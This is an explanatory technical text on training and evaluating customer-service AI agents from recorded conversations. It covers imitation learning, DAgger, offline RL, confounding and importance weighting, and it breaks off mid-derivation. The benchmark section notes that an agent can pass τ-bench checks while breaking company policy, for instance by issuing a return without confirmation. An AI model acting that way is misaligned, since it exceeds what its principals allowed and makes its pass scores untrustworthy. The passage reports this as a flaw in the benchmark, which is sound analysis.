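# Improving customer-service agents from recorded conversations without live testing

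## Service logs and the ways an agent learns from them

A customer-service agent is a person or a program that answers customers, looks up their orders and accounts, and carries out actions such as refunds. AI agents built on large language models now handle a substantial share of these conversations from start to finish. Companies keep a record of each conversation, called a *service log*, which contains the messages, the software tools the agent used and what they returned, and any outcome, such as a refund, a transfer to a colleague or a rating. An *episode* is one complete recorded conversation.

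*Offline learning* means improving an agent from a fixed set of such records, with no new interactions until training has finished. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions that lead to good outcomes. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) contrast it with online learning, in which an agent acts, observes what follows, updates itself and acts again. Offline learning appeals to companies because they already have the records and don't need to experiment on customers. The difficulty is predicting what will happen under a new agent from records of what happened under the old one.

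### How an AI service agent works

An AI service agent consists of a language model, a set of tools and a set of instructions. A program sends the model the instructions, the conversation so far and a description of each tool, all as text. The model then either writes a message to the customer or requests a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This continues until the agent closes the case or hands it to a person.

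Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe agents of this kind at Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. The agent that answers "Where is my card?" has three tools, which read the customer's profile, check the delivery and order a replacement card. Its instructions contain the *company policy* (the business rules it must follow) and a routine, which is the written procedure for human staff turned into ordered steps. The agent retrieves the tracking data, compares it with the expected date, asks about the address, such as whether there is a concierge, and offers a new card if nothing else works.

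### One refund request in the log

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) includes two condensed service logs of refund enquiries, one of which went wrong. Both come from Keeta, the food-delivery business of the Chinese company Meituan.

On 1 August 2026 a customer in Saudi Arabia wrote that the money had gone but the order had never been confirmed. The agent called a tool that finds the order under discussion. It returned nothing, so the agent asked the customer to pick an order, the only reply that company policy allows in that case. The customer's screen then showed a card suggesting a delivered order from "Merchant B" for 34.68 riyals. The customer answered that the order was from Merchant A. The agent looked up the Merchant B order anyway and reported that it had arrived and had no refund request. The customer repeated that the missing order was from Merchant A and said it was for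 desserts. The agent acknowledged this, but the next card still showed Merchant B. The customer pressed "confirm" on it, and the agent passed the case to a human colleague without checking the right order. The exchange lasted five and a half minutes, with 15 log entries and eight tool calls.

The log of this episode records every message, every tool call and its result (order completed on 29 July, no refund history), both cards, the button press and the transfer. In another episode it might also include a refund and a rating. Jiang and colleagues work with four of the separate streams behind this readable version: the requests sent to the model, the agent's outputs and tool calls, the saved state, and what the customer saw. The streams can differ. At three points in their other refund episode, the agent generated replies that never reached the customer, so anyone who learned from the model's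 outputs alone would misread the conversation.

Logs of human agents often contain less detail. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the steps human agents had taken from about 350,000 transcripts at the communications company Dialpad. For a sample of the calls, they also had the model guess, from a catalogue, which tools each call had involved. Research datasets can record such actions directly. For *Action-Based Conversations Dataset*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) asked trained crowd workers to play the agents in 10,042 conversations, and recorded each button they pressed alongside the messages. Researchers can therefore check whether an agent validated the purchase before offering the refund, as the guidelines required.

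### What the log leaves out

Service logs often don't show what the customer really wanted. The Keeta customer may have wanted either the money back or the desserts, but the condensed log only lists the case under refunds. Customers usually understand their problem but have only a rough idea of the remedy, which is why Chen and colleagues (2021) gave the customers in their dataset a short prompt instead of step-by-step instructions. *TeleTune* (Chen, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same gap in records of people using office software by having a language model guess the goal from the whole sequence of recorded actions.

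The logs also lack what a human agent knew from elsewhere, such as another screen, a conversation with a supervisor, or customary practice in the job. Jiang and colleagues at one stage inserted turns from human support conversations into their training records to improve the tone, and found that this risked adding facts that only a human operator could know. An AI agent trained on such a turn learns to state things it cannot find out. To address this, the system in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) has human agents flag the policies and unwritten practices they relied on that the system lacked.

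The largest gap in the log is what would have happened after a different reply. If the agent had asked for the Merchant A order at the first correction, the customer might have found it in the list and had a refund within a minute, or the agent might have learned that the payment had failed and no such order existed. The log records only what followed the wrong lookup, and nobody can rerun the conversation with the same customer. Jiang and colleagues therefore cut a failed episode at the first wrong decision before training on it, since the later turns belong to a situation that a better agent would not have reached.

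The cause of a failure can also be unclear. In the refund episode, the order-finding tool kept returning the Merchant B order after the customer's correction, so the fault lay partly in the tool, which retraining the model would not fix.

Customer ratings fill few of these gaps. Nubank asks customers right after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the service, but Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can raise this score by sending hard cases to human staff, which means resolving fewer cases automatically. A rating also reflects circumstances outside the agent's control as well as its conduct. In Keeta's other refund episode, an annoyed customer never learned the status of the refund, yet the review found that the agent had done the only thing company policy allowed.

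### Notation

A few symbols make later arguments shorter.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund episode |
|---|---|---|
| $o_t$ | what reaches the agent before its step $t$: a message or a tool result | the customer's first correction |
| $a_t$ | the agent's action at step $t$: a reply, a tool call or a transfer | looking up the Merchant B order |
| $h_t$ | the history, $(o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ | everything before that lookup |
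| $r$ | the outcome, expressed as a number | 0, if only a resolved request counts as 1 |
| $e$ | the episode, $(o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T, r)$ | the whole conversation and its ending |
| $\pi(a \mid h)$ | the decision rule: the probability of action $a$ after history $h$ | how likely the agent was to look up that order |

The reinforcement-learning literature calls $\pi$ a "policy", a word that here always means the company's rules. The *logging agent*, human or AI, produced the records with decision rule $\pi_{\text{log}}$. The *candidate agent*, which the company is thinking of deploying, has decision rule $\pi_{\text{new}}$. The value of a decision rule is the average outcome over the conversations it would produce:

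$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \pi}[\,r\,]$$

A company has episodes from $\pi_{\text{log}}$ and wants to know $V(\pi_{\text{new}})$. Jiang and colleagues add a symbol, $c$, for the company policy, tools and prompt in force, and write $\pi(a \mid h, c)$. This is useful whenever the rules change between episodes, because a refund that was correct in March may break the rules in June.

### Three ways to use the records

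**Changing the weights.** A model's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine which text it produces. The simplest method is imitation: show the model each recorded history and adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the recorded action becomes more probable, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_{e}\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

An agent trained to imitate recorded episodes also copies their mistakes, so the choice of episodes is important. Developers can discard the failures or train the model to prefer a corrected reply over the recorded one. *AgentBrew* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents, instead rewrites the task to fit what the agent did. It removes the agent's recorded reasoning, keeps the tool calls and their results, and has a language model infer an instruction that the episode did fulfil. This would make the Keeta episode a fair demonstration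 of how to report the status of a Merchant B order.

**Writing procedures into the instructions.** This method changes the model's instructions and leaves its weights as they are. A person or another language model reads the records and writes procedures such as "if the customer rejects the suggested order, ask for the right one before any lookup". Staff can read, debate and delete these procedures. Chen and colleagues' *TeleTune* automates the editing. A language model proposes changes to a written library, and the program keeps a change only if the library then helps predict people's recorded actions in episodes set aside for checking.

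**Retrieving stored lessons during a conversation.** The agent searches a store of lessons outside the model for the few that seem to fit the current case. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which retrieved text is added to the model's prompt before it answers. *From Transcripts to AI Agents* (2026) fills the store with knowledge extracted from call transcripts, and *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) builds a knowledge base from old conversations for contact centres that have none. The store can hold far more than would fit in the agent's instructions. The main weakness is the search, because the agent can't use a lesson that the search fails to find.

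A single service can use all three. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed system in which reviewers replay stored conversations to find where each failure arose. If the help articles have a gap, the knowledge base is updated. If the right article was there but ranked too low, the case becomes training data for the ranking model. If the model that makes the final decision chose poorly among good articles, the case becomes a training pair for that model. Faulty rules and prompts are rewritten.

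### One episode, or all the episodes of a task

A *task* is a kind of request that recurs across customers, such as a refund for an order that was charged but never confirmed. For any of the three uses, a company has to decide how many episodes to base each lesson on.

*Per-episode reuse* stores or imitates single conversations, or draws a lesson from each one separately. From the Keeta episode alone, an agent can learn to drop the old order once the customer has rejected it, which is sensible. It could just as easily learn to send customers with unconfirmed orders straight to a human, because this conversation ended that way, and it would have no evidence within the episode that this second lesson is bad and the first is good.

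*Per-task aggregation* groups the episodes of one task and draws a common lesson, procedure or success rate from them. With 400 such episodes, a company could count how often the suggested order was the wrong one, and compare the outcomes when agents asked again with those when they went ahead. Laskar and colleagues took this approach. They sorted transcripts by the purpose of the call, extracted the sequence of steps from each, clustered similar sequences and had a language model write one representative procedure for each of the 858 clusters. Automated checks for missing steps, contradictions and rule violations left 130 procedures, of which domain experts kept 80.

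Grouping episodes can also introduce errors. Under the guidelines in Chen and colleagues' 2021 dataset, a customer's question about a recent purchase might fall under any of more than a dozen order-status procedures, and a lesson averaged over several of them may suit none. Grouping can also obscure rare cases. *TeleTune* derives its workflows, which are whole procedures, from several episodes, but derives each short rule for a single decision from one failure.

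### Why companies avoid live trials, and what they give up

The direct way to learn $V(\pi_{\text{new}})$ is a *live test*, in which the candidate agent serves some real customers, ideally alongside the current agent and with customers assigned at random. Companies have good reasons to limit these tests.

The most obvious constraint is harm. Gupta and colleagues note that one bad conversation can lose a customer and that, in banking, one wrong action can be expensive. Nubank therefore started each new version of its card agent on 1 percent of traffic. The next constraint is time. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on changes to online shops at the e-commerce company Shopify, reports that a statistically significant result usually takes weeks, during which a bad design keeps annoying shoppers. It adds that this risk leads merchants to test small, safe changes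 and avoid bold ones.

Live tests can need more traffic than a company has. To detect a rise in the share of resolved requests from 70 to 72 percent, a standard test (5 percent significance, 80 percent power) needs roughly 8,000 conversations with each agent. For a task that comes up 200 times a day, split evenly between the two agents, the test would take about 80 days, and a company with ten candidate versions cannot wait that long for each. Running a test agent on the real tools without real customers is also difficult. Laskar and colleagues list the obstacles: limits on the number of tool calls, the danger of altering real customer data, and often the lack of a separate test environment.

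A company that stays offline loses the only measurement that includes real customers reacting to the new agent. It also loses random assignment, which separates the effect of a change from everything else that happened that month. Castelo and colleagues' own validation shows how hard random assignment is to replace. They compared shops before and after a design change and had to discard every case that a promotion, a season or a price change might explain, which left them with 20 shops. They still call the live comparison the gold standard.

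### Learning offline and evaluating offline

Making a candidate agent and evaluating it are separate steps, and a team can do either one offline. A team that writes a new refund procedure from last month's logs and puts it straight into a 1 percent live test has learned offline and evaluated live. Laskar and colleagues trained no models, but used scenarios derived from old transcripts to compare 17 existing ones in simulation. Jiang and colleagues train a candidate on recorded failures and test it in simulation. The candidate must then pass a live comparison with the current agent and receive human sign-off.

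Offline evaluation usually relies on a *proxy metric*, a score that stands in for the live result the company cares about. When the same episodes are used for both learning and scoring, the score overstates the candidate's performance because the candidate has already learned from those episodes. Jiang and colleagues use separate episodes for learning and scoring.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

Service logs are full of private data, and companies seldom publish them. Much of the research therefore uses public benchmarks, in which a *simulated customer*, a language model with a script, replaces the real one. The best known is τ-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), built at the company Sierra. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each a fixed test case that can be run many times.

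Each task gives the agent a company policy and tools that read and change a database of customers and orders. The simulated customer has instructions that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to hear how much each would save. Her instructions allow only one correct outcome. However the conversation goes, the agent succeeds if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and the agent's messages contain both figures, 54.04 and 41.64.

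The check is fast and objective, but, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can pass it while breaking company policy, for example by issuing the return without asking for confirmation. They also run each task repeatedly to measure consistency. Their metric, pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ attempts at the same task. They estimate it for each task as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, where $c$ is the number of successes in $n$ runs, and average the estimates over tasks. An agent that succeeds in six of eight runs scores 0.75 for $k=1$ but only 0.21 for $k=4$.

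*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) let the customer act as well as the agent. It added a telecoms domain in which the simulated customer has a mock phone and must switch off airplane mode or restart the device when the agent asks. The domain has 114 tasks, drawn from 2,285 generated combinations of faults. A task counts as solved when the final state passes set checks, such as whether the phone has service. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) later added a banking domain where the agent must first find the relevant rules among about 700 documents.

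These customers are all simulated, and they make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 40 percent of the original retail conversations they examined, and critical errors in 12 percent. In telecoms, where the phone's state constrains what the customer can do, the figures were 16 and 6 percent. The answer keys also have faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, part of a public leaderboard, lists known problems in the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 airline tasks and directs readers to a version without them.

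## Why an agent trained on old conversations can fail in new ones

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in the recorded conversations and those the candidate agent will face. The agent causes part of this difference, because its replies change what customers say next. The rest comes from how the company gathered the records and from what has changed since then.

### Compounding error

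In a conversation, the agent's reply becomes part of the history $h_t$ on which its next reply depends. By contrast, when a program misreads a scanned invoice, the error doesn't change the next invoice it receives. Suppose an agent trained on transcripts of experienced staff looks up the wrong order and the customer objects. Experienced staff seldom provoked such objections, so the agent has few examples of how to answer them and is more likely to make another mistake.

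Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected cost of a conversation of $T$ turns, where each turn costs between 0 (handled well) and 1 (handled badly). Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the imitating agent chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over histories that the expert produced. Then

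$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{log}}) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

The square arises because the agent has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and up to $T$ further turns can go wrong after it. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is tight, meaning that the total error grows this fast in some problems.

If an agent has a 2 percent chance at each turn of moving the conversation into a situation the recordings don't cover, the chance that it avoids this for 15 turns is $0.98^{15} \approx 0.74$. About 26 percent of 15-turn conversations therefore reach such a situation. The rest of the conversation then depends on whether the agent can return to a situation the recordings cover.

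| Length of conversation | Share that leave the record | Average turns off the record, if the agent never returns | Average turns off the record, if each departure lasts two turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 turns | 26% | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 30 turns | 45% (at least one departure) | 7.7 | 1.2 |

Doubling the length of a conversation multiplies the number of turns in situations missing from the recorded data by three and a half if the agent can't get back to recorded situations, but only doubles it if the agent can. The agent won't necessarily fail on those turns, since a large language model is trained on much more than the company's log and may handle an unfamiliar objection perfectly well.

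A test on recorded histories misses all of this because it puts the agent back on the recorded path before every turn. The agent in the example therefore looks excellent, agreeing with the records in 98 percent of turns. Scoring its replies together as one conversation doesn't solve the problem. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) criticises a common success measure for booking systems that combines the new system's replies with the customer's old messages, so the customer may be answering a question the new system never asked.

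### Letting an expert correct the agent's own conversations

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The developer first trains an agent on the expert's records. That agent then acts for itself, and the expert states, for each situation it reached, what the right action would have been. The developer adds these answers to the data, retrains the agent on everything and repeats the cycle. The training data thus come to include the agent's own typical mistakes, each with a way out of it. The bound becomes

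$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le J(\pi_{\text{log}}) + uT\varepsilon,$$

plus a constant that does not depend on the length. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error on histories that the agent itself produces, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the conversation if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

The growth is linear only if $u$ stays small as conversations get longer, meaning that the expert can repair a mistake within a few turns. The expert can usually do this if the agent looks up the wrong order, but may not be able to if it accidentally closes the customer's account. In the worst case, $u$ is as large as $T$, and correction is no better than plain imitation. The method also needs an expert to annotate new conversations with real or simulated customers, so it is not strictly offline learning.

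More recent theory has weakened the case against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study imitation with the log-probability objective that language models use. Ross and colleagues hold the error per turn fixed while the conversation gets longer. Foster and colleagues ask instead how small the error becomes after training on $n$ whole episodes. Suppose the expert always does the same thing after the same history, the model is able to represent the expert's decision rule, and the outcome $r$ of a conversation lies between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

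$$V(\pi_{\text{log}}) - V(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le \frac{8\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of decision rules the model could have learned. The length of the conversation does not appear. The proof rests on the fact that expert and imitator have identical histories up to the first departure, so it is enough to bound the chance of departing anywhere in the episode. With a million possible rules, 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the loss is at most 1.4 percentage points. For a model with billions of weights the number of rules is so vast that the formula gives no useful figure.

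The result also requires the agent to use the same weights at every turn, as a language model does. If each turn has its own weights instead, the loss grows in proportion to the length of the conversation, which is still slower than growing with the square of the length.

Service staff break one of the assumptions, since two people often answer the same message differently. When experts vary like this, the guaranteed loss shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ episodes, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Foster and colleagues show that when every turn can add to the loss, the number of episodes needed can again grow with the square of the conversation length. A small model may also be unable to represent what the staff do. For that case, Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the gap between the trained model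 and the best model of its kind can grow at least in proportion to conversation length under any objective in the style of next-token prediction.

Experiments with language-model agents show that errors build up, although the clearest ones involve software repair, not customer service. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, compared the working sessions of a weaker "student" model with those of a stronger "expert" and found that the two drifted further apart as a session went on. They attribute the drift to two causes: the student changes the files it works on, and it rereads its own earlier text before each step. A service agent has both problems, because its actions affect the customer and the order database, and it also rereads its own earlier text.

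Lauffer and colleagues addressed this by letting the student start a task and having the expert take over at a random point. In one session, the student searched for a bug for 29 turns without finding it before the expert took over and fixed it. A model with 7 billion weights solved 14 percent more test tasks when trained on the expert's part of such sessions than when trained by plain imitation, and a model with 32 billion weights solved 13 percent more. These gains are relative, and they are modest given how much scores vary between set-ups. For example, one rival model solved 36.4 percent of the tasks when Lauffer and colleagues ran it, but its makers reported 40.2 percent.

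*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original method. At each turn, either the student or a stronger teacher is chosen at random to act. The teacher supplies the right action either way, and the teacher's share of the turns falls as training proceeds. On 466 software tasks, a student with 4 billion weights solved 27.3 percent after this training, compared with 22.9 percent after imitation alone. A student with 8 billion weights solved 29.8 percent, compared with 23.4 percent after imitation alone.

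Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With imitation, the gap fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as the training data grew. With correction, it stayed near 0.10. However, training only on the student's own sessions was not enough. It raised the smaller student to just 23.4 percent, which Li and colleagues attribute to early sessions that went wrong too soon for the student to learn much from them.

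### Actions the log does not contain

An agent that only imitates staff can't be expected to outperform them. To do better, it must choose some actions more often than they did, so it needs a way to predict how those actions would turn out. Many methods therefore learn a *value estimate*, $\hat{Q}(h,a)$, which predicts the outcome if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and then follows its own decision rule.

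The accuracy of these estimates depends on the log's *coverage*, which is how often the records contain the actions the candidate agent would take in the situations where it would take them. If staff offered a voucher in 500 similar cases, the estimate for a voucher is based on 500 outcomes. If they never offered one, the model still produces an estimate, but it could be far from the truth because there are no recorded outcomes to constrain it.

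Such errors matter more because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, which favours actions whose estimates are too high. Suppose ten possible replies would each resolve 60 percent of cases, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 75 percent on average, so the company will expect far more resolved cases than the 60 percent the chosen reply delivers.

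Training can make the error grow. When the outcome arrives only at the end, many methods set the estimate for one turn equal to the best estimate for the next:

$$\hat{Q}(h_t,a_t) \leftarrow \max_{a}\, \hat{Q}(h_{t+1},a).$$

If the model overrates a reply at turn six, its estimates at turn five are therefore too high as well, and the error spreads back to the start of the conversation. An agent that learned live would try the reply, see it fail and lower the estimate, but an agent trained only on recordings can't make that correction. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment with a simulated running robot whose performance first rose and then collapsed as training on a fixed dataset continued. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the collapse. Reweighting old episodes to resemble the new agent's conversations can't help with replies that never occur in the recordings, because there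 are no episodes of them to reweight.

In dialogue, the result can be gibberish. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, trained chatbots on about 45,000 recorded pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. Each word was an action chosen from 20,000 options, so the data covered only a tiny part of the possibilities. A bot trained without safeguards and rewarded for asking questions did almost nothing else, and its questions included "where did you say to me?". Today's language models write far better than these bots, but their fluency does not make an estimate of the value of an untried refund offer more accurate.

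There are two main remedies. One is to keep the candidate agent close to the logging agent, by training it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \alpha\, D(\pi_{\text{new}}, \pi_{\text{log}}),$$

where $D$ measures how much the two decision rules differ and $\alpha$ sets the price of differing. The agent then seldom strays to actions without data. The cost is that it also stays close to the logging agent's weaknesses. Suppose staff who heard that the suggested order was wrong asked for the right one in 10 percent of cases and carried on regardless in the other 90, and that asking worked much better. A strong penalty on any change in these probabilities would hold the new agent near 10 percent.

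Levine and colleagues discuss a looser rule that forbids only actions the logging agent almost never took. This rule would let the new agent ask every time, because the log contains enough cases of asking. Someone still has to decide how rare an action must be before the rule excludes it. Many versions also require estimating how likely the logging agent was to take each action, which nobody knows exactly for human staff.

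The other remedy, *pessimistic* offline reinforcement learning, lowers the estimate for an action when the evidence is thin:

$$\hat{Q}_{\text{low}}(h,a) = \hat{Q}(h,a) - \alpha\,\sigma(h,a),$$

where $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the estimate. Say an old procedure resolved 280 of 400 cases and a new one 9 of 12. Their success rates are 70 and 75 percent, with standard errors of about 2 and 12.5 points. With $\alpha = 1$ the lowered estimates are roughly 68 and 62 percent, and the agent keeps the old procedure. If the new one really does resolve 75 percent, the company loses five points on every case. It also never finds out, because an agent that avoids the new procedure adds no records of it to the log.

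Pessimism is also difficult in practice because neural networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly. According to Levine and colleagues, imperfect uncertainty estimates leave the agent either too cautious to improve or still able to exploit overrated actions. Some methods avoid this problem by directly lowering high value estimates for actions outside the data, without calculating $\sigma$. The simplest version underrates actions in general, so a common variant also raises the value estimates for recorded actions.

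Jaques and colleagues combined the two remedies. They penalised bots for departing from a general language model, rather than from the agent in the recorded conversations, and used the lowest of several value estimates. In live chats with 80 people, these bots got better ratings than bots trained with a leading earlier method. The chats were casual, so they did not test whether the bots could follow company rules, such as those on refunds.

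In tests on simulated robots, the benefit of a pessimistic value estimate depended heavily on the data. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, trained the robots offline and then let them keep learning by acting. When the data came from fairly skilled robots and covered a narrow range of actions, an ordinary value estimate ruined the trained behaviour, and the average score fell to zero at one point. A pessimistic estimate prevented this. When the data came from random movements and covered the possible actions well, the two estimates did about equally well. Service logs probably resemble the narrow data, since staff follow procedures and rarely act at random.

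### Hidden reasons for an action

A log can be misleading even if it contains many examples of every action. For example, it might contain 200 refund requests. Staff refunded the money immediately in half of them and checked the order first in the other half. Some cases were simple and others were disputed, perhaps because the courier had a signature for the parcel.

| | Immediate refund | Check first |
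|---|---|---|
| Simple cases resolved | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Disputed cases resolved | 6 of 20 (30%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| All cases resolved | 78 of 100 (78%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

Checking first works better in both simple and disputed cases, yet immediate refunds look much better when the two types are combined. This happens because staff mostly gave immediate refunds in simple cases, which tend to end well whatever the agent does. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The general problem is *confounding*, which occurs when something that influenced the choice of action also influenced the outcome.

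If the log records which cases were disputed, the remedy is to compare checking and refunding separately for simple and disputed cases, then average the results. Half of the 200 cases were simple, so checking every time would resolve about $(95+50)/2 = 72.5$ percent, and refunding every time about $(90+30)/2 = 60$ percent. These estimates assume that the cases within each row are otherwise alike.

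Now suppose the staff saw the courier's signature on another screen and the log doesn't include it. The company can then see only the bottom row of the table. If it follows that row, it will tell its agent to refund immediately, expecting to resolve 78 percent of cases, but the agent will resolve only 60 percent. Its own staff did better, resolving 137 of the 200 cases, or 68.5 percent.

An agent that imitates people would also do slightly worse than they do, resolving about 66 percent of cases, even though it reproduces their visible behaviour perfectly. It can't tell the two kinds of case apart, so it copies the overall rate and refunds immediately in half of each kind.

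More records of the same kind don't help. With 200,000 cases the company would know the 78 and the 59 percent very precisely and would still choose wrongly. The totals could be the same if no hidden difference existed and immediate refunds really were better. Without further assumptions, the log gives only a wide range for how many cases each policy would resolve. An immediate refund resolved 78 of the 100 cases in which staff tried it, and could have resolved anywhere from none to all of the other 100, so refunding every time would resolve between 39 and 89 percent. For checking every time, the range is 29.5 to 79.5 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the company can't tell from the log which policy is better.

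Staff can add the hidden fact to the data by noting why they acted, as in *Agent-in-the-Loop*. Assigning actions at random also works, because it breaks the link between the kind of case and the action. With an AI agent, the logs already contain any such fact if the company stored everything the model received. The readable transcript alone may not be enough, since it can omit account data that the model received.

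In this example, per-task aggregation gives the wrong answer if the log labels both kinds of request "refund", but the right one if it labels them "simple refund" and "disputed refund". The result therefore depends on whether the log contains the distinctions that matter.

### Cases the log misses and rules it outlives

At many companies a bot takes every request first and passes on what it can't handle, so the records of human staff contain mostly requests the bot couldn't resolve. Suppose 1,000 refund requests arrive, 800 simple and 200 disputed, and the bot resolves 720 of the simple ones and 40 of the disputed ones. Staff receive the remaining 80 simple and 160 disputed cases. Disputes then make up two thirds of their log, compared with one fifth of all requests.

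At the success rates in the table above, an agent that always checks first would resolve 65 percent of the cases in the staff's log but 86 percent of all requests. An estimate from the bot's own log of resolved cases would be too high, at 93 percent. A company can correct for the mix of cases if the log labels each kind and contains some of each, but it can't correct for cases that are missing from the log. Customers the bot has already failed to help may also be more annoyed, so even a simple case in the staff's log may differ from a simple case in a new request.

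People may write differently to an AI agent than to a person. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that messages to AI assistants were shorter, blunter, less formal and grammatically simpler, while the amount of detail and emotion stayed about the same. According to the paper, a model trained only on polished conversations between people may struggle with such messages. However, *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that, across eight languages, people adapted their word choice to their partner at about the same rate whether the partner was a person or a language model.

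The two results are compatible because someone can write curtly to a machine from the start and still adopt its words at the usual rate. In an earlier study (Bhatt and Rios, 2021), people did adapt differently to bots, and *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* says this was probably because bots at that time gave incoherent replies. If so, logs from an old chatbot are a poor guide to how customers will write to a new one.

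Company policy also changes. Suppose a company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, and 90 percent of its recorded requests for refunds 20 days after purchase predate the change. An agent that imitates the whole log will approve most such requests, which the new policy forbids. Putting the current policy in the agent's instructions helps, but the old training examples still make it more likely to approve them. If each episode is stored with the policy in force at the time ($c$ in Jiang and colleagues' notation), a developer can find the outdated records and remove or relabel them.

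New products are another problem, since the log has no conversations about a phone that went on sale last week. Customers can also change their behavior in response to the agent. If they learn that the new agent gives refunds without checking, more people may ask for refunds they aren't owed, and the old records don't include those requests.

### What a larger log cures

| Cause of failure | Effect of more records from the same source | What else helps |
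|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Fewer mistakes per turn, but few examples of recovering from the new agent's own mistakes | Expert corrections of the new agent's conversations |
| Poor coverage | Helps with rare actions, not with ones the logging agent never takes | Deliberately trying other actions; staying close to the logging agent; pessimism |
| Hidden reasons | None, apart from a more precise wrong answer | Recording the reasons; random assignment |
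| Selected cases | Helps if the missing kinds of case sometimes appear | Records from all incoming requests; reweighting |
| Changed rules, products or customers | Recent records help, while older ones can do harm | Dating records and storing the rules in force |

More recordings help when an action is rare, but not when staff never took it. If staff offer a voucher in 1 percent of cases, 100,000 episodes contain about 1,000 vouchers, which is enough for a fair estimate of their effect, provided staff didn't offer them for reasons missing from the records. Even a million episodes would contain no vouchers if company policy had always forbidden them.

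The size of any of these effects in a real service can't be calculated from theory, because the bounds describe worst cases and are often far from what happens. For the agent with a 2 percent error rate, $T^2\varepsilon$ allows 4.5 additional bad turns in a 15-turn conversation, twice the average number of turns the agent would spend off the record even if it never recovered. At an error rate of 10 percent, the bound is 22.5 additional bad turns, which is more than the whole conversation and so rules out nothing. Foster and colleagues concede that the usual theoretical assumptions are often too coarse to explain why imitation is unstable in practice. In 2020 Levine and colleagues knew of no non-trivial condition on a set of records that would guarantee a near-optimal agent.

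The formulas also depend on quantities that a service log doesn't contain. A company would need to know how often its candidate agent gets into situations unlike those in the log, how many turns a customer will tolerate while it recovers, and how often staff acted on information missing from the log. It can learn the first only by letting the agent hold conversations, and the last only by asking the staff or assigning actions at random.

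## Estimating a new agent's results from another agent's conversations

*Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the average outcome a candidate agent would achieve, $V(\pi_{\text{new}})$, from conversations that a different agent held. As the log grows, its average outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i r_i$, approaches the logging agent's own expected outcome, $V(\pi_{\text{log}})$, because that agent chose the actions that led to those outcomes. If the logging agent resolved 46 percent of cases, the average is 46 percent whichever candidate the company is evaluating.

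### Importance weighting

An example log contains 1,000 conversations in which the customer rejected the order the agent had suggested. The logging agent picked its next step at random. In 200 conversations it asked for the right order, and 140 of those (70 percent) were resolved. In the other 800 it continued without asking, and 320 (40 percent) were resolved. The new agent would ask in 80 percent of cases. Conversations with the question make up 20 percent of the log but would make up 80 percent of the new agent's conversations, so each should count four times. Each of the others should count a quarter, by the same reasoning. The new agent's estimated resolution rate is $(4 \times 140 + 0.25 \times 320)/1000 = 64$ percent.

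The same idea works for whole conversations. The probability of an episode under a decision rule $\pi$ is

$$p_\pi(e) = \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} P(o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]\,P(r \mid h_T, a_T).$$

The factors written $P$ describe how customers and tools respond. They are the same for both agents, so they cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

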